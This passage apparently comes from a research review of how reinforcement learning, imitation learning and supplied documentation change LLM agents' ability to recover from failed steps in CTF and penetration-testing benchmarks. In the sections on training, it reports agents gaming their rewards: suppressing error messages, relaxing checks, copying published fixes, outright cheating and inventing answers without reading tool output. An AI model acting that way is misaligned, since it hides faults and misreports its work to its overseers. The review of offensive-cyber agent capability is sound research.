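The rise from one to eight tasks on AutoPenBench is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise from three to six on Cybench could easily be. Some Cybench tasks come from HackTheBox competitions, and some of the training walkthroughs came from HackTheBox, so the two may overlap. Agentic reinforcement learning by itself added only two tasks on one benchmark and one on the other. Most of the gain appeared when this training followed the first stage, perhaps because the model then succeeded often enough to learn from the reward.

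Kong and colleagues say that the second stage teaches the agent to correct its own errors, but they report no measure of self-correction. Their AutoPenBench result fits this claim: the fully trained model completed 33 percent of subtasks, compared with 30 percent for the untrained model, but finished eight times as many tasks. It may have got past failures that stopped the untrained model near the end. It could also have made fewer errors where they mattered most, or found routes outside the benchmark's expected solution, which the subtasks follow. The trained model also used 31 percent fewer tokens on Cybench, which would fit either fewer failed steps or quicker recovery.

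The reward in the second stage did not reliably favor recovery. The agent earned a reward for capturing the flag, plus a small bonus for each command that ran and an equal penalty for each that failed. With the paper's values, a run of eight harmless commands would earn slightly more than a run that failed three times and then captured the flag.

#### Fewer broken scripts

In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on automatically generated cryptography challenges with at most four tool calls per attempt. The share of the model's code that ran without error rose from about 39 to 56 percent, mostly in the first 30 of roughly 250 training steps. The share of attempts that solved the challenge rose more gradually, from 10 to 30 percent.

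When more of the code runs, fewer steps fail, so the early gain was mainly in *p*. The model also often wrote a valid script but then made up an answer without waiting for the output. This made recovery impossible because the model could not have noticed a failure. The researchers added a penalty for making up answers this way.

After training without hints, the model solved 88 percent of the test challenges at least once in eight attempts. The size of the gain is unclear because the paper gives the untrained score as 35 percent in the introduction and 10 percent in its tables. The 10 percent covers all 50 test challenges, but according to the text, the 88 percent comes from the easy ones. The trained model was unreliable, solving only 24 percent of challenges in at least five of the eight attempts.

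On picoCTF, a public set of 120 varied challenges, the same model solved 8 percent, about one point more than before training. Two versions trained with hints reached 18 percent. Most picoCTF challenges come with files that the agent could not process well, so this was a hard test of transfer.

Muzsai and colleagues trained only on easy challenges. On harder ones, the model rarely earned the reward for a correct answer and instead optimized for the smaller rewards for correct formatting and syntax. This makes recovery harder to teach, because a weak model almost never completes the tasks that most require it.

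#### Knowledge and strategy

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's security analysis without adding security knowledge. In the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning raised an 8-billion-parameter security model's scores on two security analysis tests by 5.8 and 9.7 percentage points, while its score on a security knowledge test fell by 2.4 points. The model answered questions and did not act as an agent, so the tests did not measure recovery from failed steps.

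There is also some evidence that agents can learn to pivot. In *Trident* (2026), an agent trained in simulated networks learned to give up on suspicious machines after repeated failures. The design of *Mastermind* (2026) could separate pivots from repairs more clearly. It trains the part of the system that proposes strategies but not the agent that carries them out, so any improvement must come from better choices of approach.

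### Imitation of runs that contain errors

The only study here that measures something close to recovery before and after training used imitation learning. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) created 9,464 artificial trajectories from published CTF solutions. One language model played a participant instructed to make deliberate mistakes, and another simulated the computer's responses and gave hints when the participant got stuck. The researchers kept runs that ended with the correct flag and trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on them.

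Average success on three sets of CTFs rose from 13.3 to 23.2 percent for the smallest model and from 22.0 to 33.4 percent for the largest. The researchers also counted how often an agent got stuck in a loop, which they defined as taking the same action three times in a row. This rate fell by 3 to 29 percentage points for every model size on every test set.

They then tried cleaner recordings, in which one model wrote the whole run at once. These had fewer turns and few errors. The table compares the results for Qwen3-8B:

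| Recordings used for training | InterCode-CTF: looped / solved | NYU-CTF: looped / solved | Cybench: looped / solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36% / 42% | 44% / 2% | 52% / 5% |
| Clean runs | 74% / 25% | 74% / 0% | 82% / 0% |
| Runs with errors and corrections | 11% / 65% | 21% / 6% | 23% / 10% |

Training on clean recordings made the model worse than no training, and the same happened with the larger Qwen3-14B. This supports the idea that a model has to see failures in training to handle them well, but also shows that reinforcement learning isn't the only way to provide them. A new model could therefore recover better because it was trained to imitate messier recordings.

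The clean runs were also shorter, so the models may have lacked training on long exchanges as well as on errors. The researchers had the models always choose the most likely next word, which encourages loops. Less looping also doesn't necessarily mean more frequent recovery. In the audit by Yu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 repeated itself less than GPT-4.1 in the EnIGMA scaffold but didn't solve more tasks.

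In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, the same team (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also trained Qwen3 models on 486 successful real runs from working CTF environments. The largest model's average success rate rose from 22.0 to 31.9 percent, almost as high as after training on the 9,464 artificial runs. Both teacher models had attempted each challenge several times, and many challenges yielded only one success. Zhuo and colleagues name reinforcement learning as a natural next step.

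*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) raises the concern that, in this kind of training data, the flag verifies that a run succeeded but nobody checks how the agent reached it. A model could therefore learn from a lucky guess or a shortcut as readily as from a good recovery. Reinforcement learning with the flag as its reward has the same weakness.

Imitation helped in both of these studies but had no effect in *Pentest-R1*. The walkthroughs in *Pentest-R1* may have been poor training material, or the 8-billion-parameter model may have been too small to benefit. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), training Qwen3-32B to imitate 1,000 walkthroughs raised its AutoPenBench score to 72.7 percent, more than double its earlier score and three times the score of the *Pentest-R1* model. The survey still concludes that reinforcement learning produces the strongest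 gains. These results can't confirm that, because the studies used models of different sizes and different training data.

### What training on code teaches

Coding agents offer a related test because they also run commands, read errors and revise their work. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes reinforcement learning on two much larger open models. About two-thirds of the training tasks were coding and 4 percent were security. During training, the larger model's score on DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 percent, and the smaller model's rose from 48.7 to 65.7 percent.

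In a separate coding experiment, the model's average success rate in three scaffolds it had never used in training rose from about 50 to 66 percent. At least part of what it learned therefore transferred to other scaffolds.

Xiaomi also compared two ways of rewarding success in training runs of the smaller model. In one run, every solution that passed the tests earned the same reward. The agent's attempts quickly grew longer, more of them hit the limit, and the pass rate became hard to improve. The agent also increasingly used workarounds, such as code that suppresses error messages or relaxes checks. In the other run, a grader examined successful solutions and shifted reward towards the better ones. The pass rate kept improving while the number of turns stayed roughly stable.

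This is the most controlled comparison of rewards among these studies. It shows that rewarding only success can lead agents to run longer and hide errors instead of correcting them better, although Xiaomi did not count how often agents recovered from failed steps. Suppressing an error message makes recovery especially difficult because it removes information the agent needs to diagnose the fault.

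The agents also learned to look up published fixes instead of repairing the software themselves. This is a pivot in a sense, but it gives the agent no practice in diagnosis. Xiaomi removed leaked solutions from the training environments and gave no reward for confirmed cheating. The share of confirmed cases stayed below 2 percent.

#### How far the lessons carry over

A failed software test often shows what went wrong, whereas a hardened server may return nothing useful. Breaking into a system also requires more searching than fixing code does. Practice at fixing code should therefore help an agent more with repairing a broken exploit than with choosing a new line of attack.

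Zhuo and colleagues found that training on software engineering tasks transferred poorly to security challenges in two small models. The 7-billion-parameter model solved none of the challenges, and the 32-billion-parameter model solved 12.7 percent, compared with 23.2 percent for a general-purpose model of the same size and family. The smaller model often failed to follow basic instructions, so its narrow training may have damaged general skills it needed. Transfer might be much better in a large model with broader training.

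Agents can give up early even after broad training. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the larger Xiaomi model, was one of the two agents that usually did so in the study by Kang and colleagues. Xiaomi's training also penalised unusually long successful runs on tasks that the model often solved. This penalty saves tokens but may discourage an agent from trying another approach. Nobody has tested whether it caused the early stops.

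### What developers say about the source of cyber gains

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Anthropic says that it did not explicitly train the model's cyber capabilities and that they followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, an Anthropic post, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe the model's ability to develop exploits as a step change over earlier frontier models.

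The statement is narrower than some accounts suggest. The news article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on any security-related tasks. But a developer that does not explicitly train for a capability may still include some security exercises in a broad mix of coding tasks. Anthropic has since made a similar statement about Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

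If Anthropic is right, agentic reinforcement learning could still be the cause, because training for code and autonomy would give a model practice dealing with failed commands. But Anthropic also names better reasoning, and doesn't say how much each improvement contributed or whether the model recovers more often.

Other developers train for security directly. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber for security work, and Xiaomi trained its models to reproduce known vulnerabilities. Xiaomi's scores on its own security benchmark rose during training, but the models trained on coding tasks at the same time, so it is unclear which kind of task caused the gain. A second run without the security tasks would help separate the two effects.

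### From small open models to frontier models

The small-model studies establish that training on trajectories or rewards can raise the success of the same base model. Comparisons between commercial releases can't establish this. The content of the training also matters, since Qwen3-8B looped more after training on clean recordings and less after training on recordings with errors.

The size of these gains probably doesn't carry over to frontier models. Much of the early improvement in Llama-3.1-8B came from writing code that runs and waiting for the output, which frontier models already did. Llama was allowed four tool calls per attempt, and attempts in the second stage of *Pentest-R1* had eight turns. Runs this short leave room to fix an error, but little room to search at length, reach a dead end and go back, as a cyber range requires. A frontier model also completes difficult tasks more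 often before training starts, so the reward can reinforce recoveries that a small model would never produce.

*Antares* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train compact models to locate vulnerabilities, notes that the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M2 have used agentic reinforcement learning on models with hundreds of billions of parameters. This makes it likely that closed frontier models received similar training, as OpenAI has said o3 did. It does not show that such training accounts for their cyber gains.

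Open models also allow a test that outsiders can't run on closed ones. Xiaomi has released a 9-billion-parameter model, training environments and the software to train with them. A researcher could start the untrained and trained versions of the model from the same saved points in intrusion runs where a step had failed. A higher success rate after training would be evidence of better recovery. Repeating the test with larger open models would show whether the effect grows or shrinks with size.

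## Experiments that supply missing security knowledge

Security knowledge could improve recovery by helping a model diagnose a failed step and think of alternatives. Researchers can test this by giving the agent information during the task, without retraining the model. If a failure then disappears, the lack of that information probably contributed to it.

Supplied knowledge contributed to one of the changes of approach that Deng and colleagues describe. After PentestGPT v2 failed to crack passwords in an unusual format, it found another way past the login in a collection of security documents that the original version lacked. The difficulty score had prompted it to look elsewhere, so the documents alone might not have been enough.

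### Tool documentation

Deng and colleagues gave PentestGPT documentation for tools it had lacked or misused. Its completion rate on the 104 XBOW web tasks rose from 27 to 38 percent. The 27 percent figure matches PentestGPT's score with GPT-4o.

The documentation helped less than the paper's other figures suggest. Deng and colleagues classed 68 percent of failures on XBOW as capability gaps and say that better tooling resolves them. But the documentation lowered the failure rate only from 73 percent to 62 percent, a reduction of about 15 percent. It may also have prevented failed steps by giving the agent the right syntax, instead of helping it repair them. The paper doesn't report how many commands failed with and without the documentation.

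A second test used GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. The researchers added the tool layer from PentestGPT v2 to a plain agent with a command shell. This layer describes the inputs and outputs of 38 security tools and retrieves documents on general attack techniques. The researchers left walkthroughs of the test machines out of these documents. Completion on XBOW rose from 54 to 68 percent, and the agent took over nine of the 13 practice machines instead of eight. Some of this gain may come from the layer automatically trying another tool when the preferred one fails, rather than from the added knowledge.

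On GOAD, the practice Windows network, the agent took over two hosts with or without the tool layer. This fits the finding that 79 percent of failures there persisted regardless of tooling. The agent reached four hosts only after the researchers added difficulty assessment and a structured memory. It identified the attack needed for the fifth host but ran out of tokens before completing it.

Specialist knowledge was still of some use on GOAD, where Cochise, the scaffold specialised for Windows networks, did better than the other older scaffolds.

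Missing knowledge may also limit performance on the hardest tasks. Deng and colleagues entered PentestGPT v2, running on Claude Opus 4.1, in a live competition with 13 new machines whose solutions were not yet public. It took over all eight easy and medium machines and two of the three hard ones, but neither of the two in the top category. Deng and colleagues compare these two failures to the earlier failure on an undocumented protocol, where relevant knowledge was missing from both the model and the document collection.

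### Naming the weakness for the agent

To exploit a known vulnerability, an agent has to identify it and then build a working attack. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a different paper from the audit of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, tested the two stages separately on 70 web targets. If an agent failed to identify the vulnerability, the researchers gave it the public identifier and let it continue. They ran the tests with and without a knowledge base of verified example exploits.

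Five scaffolds attempted 50 of the targets with Gemini 3 Pro. Adding up their results gives 250 pairs of agent and target:

| Stage | Without the knowledge base | With the knowledge base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identified the vulnerability unaided | 134 (54%) | 217 (87%) |
| Exploited it once the identity was known | 142 (57%) | 188 (75%) |

In 51 cases without the knowledge base, an agent failed to identify the vulnerability but exploited it after receiving the identifier. An ordinary test of the whole attack would have counted all 51 as failures. If all 51 cases come from these 250 pairs, agents given the identifier exploited the vulnerability in 44 percent of the 116 cases where they had failed to identify it, and still failed in the other 56 percent.

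The second row of the table is more informative about practical knowledge, because the agents had the identifier in both settings. The example exploits cut failures from 108 to 62. Two of the scaffolds also attempted all 70 targets with both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the examples added 14 to 16 successes in each of the four combinations of scaffold and model.

However, an example exploit for a known vulnerability is close to a solution. The agents may have copied a working attack instead of learning enough to repair a broken one, and the researchers did not count repairs.

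The study also suggests that an agent can fail to use information it already has, such as a diagnosis within pages of error output. Given the knowledge base, the scaffold CyberStrikeAI exploited 54 targets with Gemini 3 Pro but only 45 with GPT-5, although it identified slightly more vulnerabilities with GPT-5. Yu and colleagues conclude from the logs that GPT-5 lost focus among long error messages, which this scaffold keeps in the same record as everything else. The gap between the models was only three targets in Hexstrike-AI, which shortens error traces and keeps its components separate.

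### Agents that attacked the right weakness and still failed

*Watching Agents Work*, an audit by Koyalwar of the security company ProjectDiscovery, examined how agents behaved when given a web target without source code or hints. It was presented at the BSides Las Vegas conference in August 2026. The audit began with 60 targets, six of which were faulty. It covered four open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and two versions of DeepSeek V4) and closed Anthropic models up to Claude Opus 4.8.

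The open models together solved 52 of the 54 usable targets, and the Anthropic models together solved 48. Koyalwar considers this difference too small to interpret. Kimi K3, the strongest open model, solved 45.

Koyalwar also read 54 failed runs by hand. In 46 of them, the agent had attacked the right vulnerability but could not finish. Only one run failed because the agent did not find the vulnerability. One agent named the correct vulnerability and technique three times in forty turns, but did something else each time. Another worked out the whole attack but failed because of one wrongly encoded character in a request. A third read the correct host name in a file, then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong host.

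The last two agents needed only a small repair. Koyalwar concludes that the agents have difficulty acting on knowledge, not acquiring it. The audit can't show whether the models lacked the skill to act or had it and didn't use it in those runs. Koyalwar tried two methods of separating these explanations, and their results differed about fivefold. Successful runs are also imperfect evidence of knowledge, because half of them departed from the intended route.

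Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern with known vulnerabilities. In about 57 percent of their samples, the agent named the right vulnerability but could not build a working exploit for it.

#### Larger targets

Agents have much more trouble finding the weakness in a large application. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, with three levels of information. Agents received only the application's address at the first level, the vulnerable pages at the second, and the type of vulnerability on each page at the third.

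GPT-5.5 did best, with an average success rate of 16.1 percent at the first level and 33.0 percent at the third. Learning the location helped most agents substantially, but learning the type as well brought a smaller, inconsistent gain. Agents failed mainly because they never reached the vulnerable page. GPT-5.5 found 35 percent of the vulnerabilities two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11 percent of those six away.

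This qualifies Koyalwar's result. Finding the weakness can be the main obstacle when the target is large, but the agent then lacks a fact about that particular application, which general security knowledge can't supply. In both studies, naming the type of weakness was rarely enough. Even when given the location and type, GPT-5.5 failed on two-thirds of the web vulnerabilities.

Liu and colleagues also tested attacks that spread through eight simulated company networks. A map of the network barely helped several agents. More specific hints, such as known vulnerabilities and the locations of leaked credentials, helped more, raising GPT-5.5's average from 31.7 to 46.3 percent.

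In one network, agents took over an internal wiki but did not search it thoroughly for the passwords that would have given them access to the next system. PentestGPT v2 also failed there, even though it had tool documentation. An experienced tester would probably know to search the wiki, so the agents may have lacked practical knowledge. But they did not fail to repair a failed step, because the previous step had worked.

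### Guidance through questions on Cybench

Cybench, the public set of CTFs, has a guided mode that breaks each task into a series of questions, the last of which always asks for the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a login protected by a one-time password. The questions ask which file contains the account details, which contains the flaw, and what type of value gets past the check. They show the agent which facts matter and in what order, but don't supply the answers.

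The researchers tested eight models on 40 tasks, with one attempt per task in each mode:

| Model | Flags without guidance | Flags with guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 3 |

Guidance added four flags in 320 attempts. The comparison is imperfect because an unguided agent had 15 steps for the whole task, while a guided agent had five for each question. Still, guidance was clearly not enough for most models. OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest average score on the questions, at 46.8 percent, but captured the flag in only 10 percent of tasks. On the hardest task, the guidance pointed to the necessary technique, but no model could carry it out.

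Guidance helped more when the agent also had better tools. With an interactive terminal and three attempts per task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet captured 8 flags without guidance and 11 with it. With guidance, it solved a task that took the first human team just over two hours, whereas the longest task it solved without guidance took 11 minutes.

All eight models date from 2024 or earlier. Cybench can show little benefit for newer models because they already score high on it. According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, scores without guidance rose from 10 percent in early 2024 to 82 percent in November 2025.

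### Documents that add little or mislead

Chacko, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Don't Help*, reanalysed 180 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 15 CTFs. The amount of written guidance varied, while the model and tools stayed the same:

| Guidance | Length in tokens | Successful runs, of 45 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Descriptions of the tools only | 591 | 35 |
| Lessons from earlier runs | 12,865 | 37 |
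| Attack templates | 17,253 | 38 |
| Lessons, templates and instructions for using them | 36,001 | 39 |

The success rate rose with each addition, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Detecting a true difference as large as the one between the first and last rows would usually take almost 300 independent runs per condition.

Chacko and colleagues propose that feedback from tools can replace written guidance. In these runs, the tools returned clearly structured results, and the agent learned within seconds whether an attack had worked, so it could use the results to correct a failed step. If this is right, supplied knowledge should help more when the same tools return raw, unstructured text, but the researchers have not yet tested this. They acknowledge that the agent already succeeded in 78 percent of runs when given only tool descriptions, which left little room for improvement.

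Irrelevant documents can make recovery harder. On one part of a challenge, the agent succeeded in two of three runs when given only the attack templates, but in one of three when given all the documents. The lessons from earlier runs had steered it towards an unsuitable technique. Three runs per condition are far too few to establish a harmful effect, but Peng and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. Three of the six scaffolds they tested did significantly better without the knowledge base. Cruiser's score rose from 42 to 57, and LuaN1aoAgent's from 83 to 90. In the logs, retrieved documents often did not match the target and led the agent to pursue a false explanation.

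The knowledge bases reliably helped only when they contained tested exploits for specific known vulnerabilities. This agrees with the large gain that Yu and colleagues found from example exploits.

### A lack of knowledge or a failure to use it

Together, the experiments suggest that agents on small targets usually identify which weakness to attack. They more often lack a working exploit or fail to correct a faulty one. Practical knowledge could still help them get an exploit working, because an agent that recognises an error message can repair the step without guessing.

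Multiple-choice quizzes don't test this sort of knowledge very well, because choosing the right answer from a list is much easier than producing the right command at the right moment. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* reports that GPT-4o answered 87.8 percent of multiple-choice questions about CTFs correctly but solved only 19.5 percent of actual tasks without retrieved hints.

Retrieved hints seem to help with more than identifying the vulnerability. In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025), removing the hints reduced the number of solved challenges in one set by 14. The number of challenges in which the agent could not identify the vulnerability rose from 18 to 24. So in at least eight more challenges, the agent without hints identified the vulnerability but didn't solve the challenge.

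Even so, a model that benefits from hints didn't necessarily lack the knowledge, because a document can also remind it of something it already knows. The model behind the agent that failed because of one wrongly encoded character could probably have explained the encoding rule if asked. In one of the company networks, GPT-5.5 tried to exploit a service with a standard tool and failed. In another run it wrote its own exploit and took over the machine, so it was evidently capable of finding an alternative.

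An evaluator could test whether a document taught the model something new or reminded it of something it already knew by first asking it the relevant question outside the task. If the model answers correctly but repairs the failed step only when the same fact appears in the prompt, it needed the reminder. If it can't answer, the document supplied new knowledge. Providing the document only after the step fails would also ensure that any benefit came from helping the model recover, rather than from preventing the failure.

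### Whether newer models gain less

Newer models probably know more about security, so supplying that knowledge may help them less. Deng and colleagues argue that retrieving tool documentation compensates for a temporary weakness of older models. Their evidence is that different scaffolds' results on XBOW were closer together with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o.

PentestAgent, the only one of the five older scaffolds that retrieves documents, does not fit this pattern. With GPT-4o it completed 34 percent of XBOW, behind VulnBot at 39 percent. With GPT-5 it led by 49 to 45 percent, and it also led the other older scaffolds in the second round with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Its lead may come from its use of several cooperating agents, but nothing in these results suggests that retrieval had become useless.

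Because stronger models have less room to improve, the table gives the share of failures that disappeared as well as the raw gains:

| Supplied information | Model | Success without → with | Failures removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published solutions to CTFs (Zhuo and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% → 40% | 10% |
| Published solutions to CTFs (Zhuo and colleagues) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36% → 46% | 16% |
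| Tool documentation (Deng and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 27% → 38% | 15% |
| Tool layer (Deng and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 54% → 68% | 30% |
| Lessons and templates (Chacko and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78% → 87% | 40% |
| Example exploits (Yu and colleagues) | Gemini 3 Pro | 57% → 75% | 43% |
| Location and type of weakness (Liu and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 | 16% → 33% | 20% |

The gains in the table are no smaller for newer models, but only the first two rows use the same tasks and the same kind of information. In those rows, from Zhuo and colleagues, the newer Claude gained more from the published solutions, possibly because it was better at turning a description into working commands. Both models still failed on more than half of the challenges.

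A model may also seem knowledgeable because it remembers the test itself. *CTFusion* (2026) tested agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on a public CTF set, with and without an instruction not to use prior knowledge of the task. The agents solved 35 of 360 problems with the instruction and 49 without it. The paper attributes much of the difference to remembered solutions, but it could also be partly chance, or the instruction may have discouraged the agents from using legitimate security knowledge. If a newer model remembers more solutions, supplied documents will appear less useful on old public tasks, even if they would help just as much on a new target.
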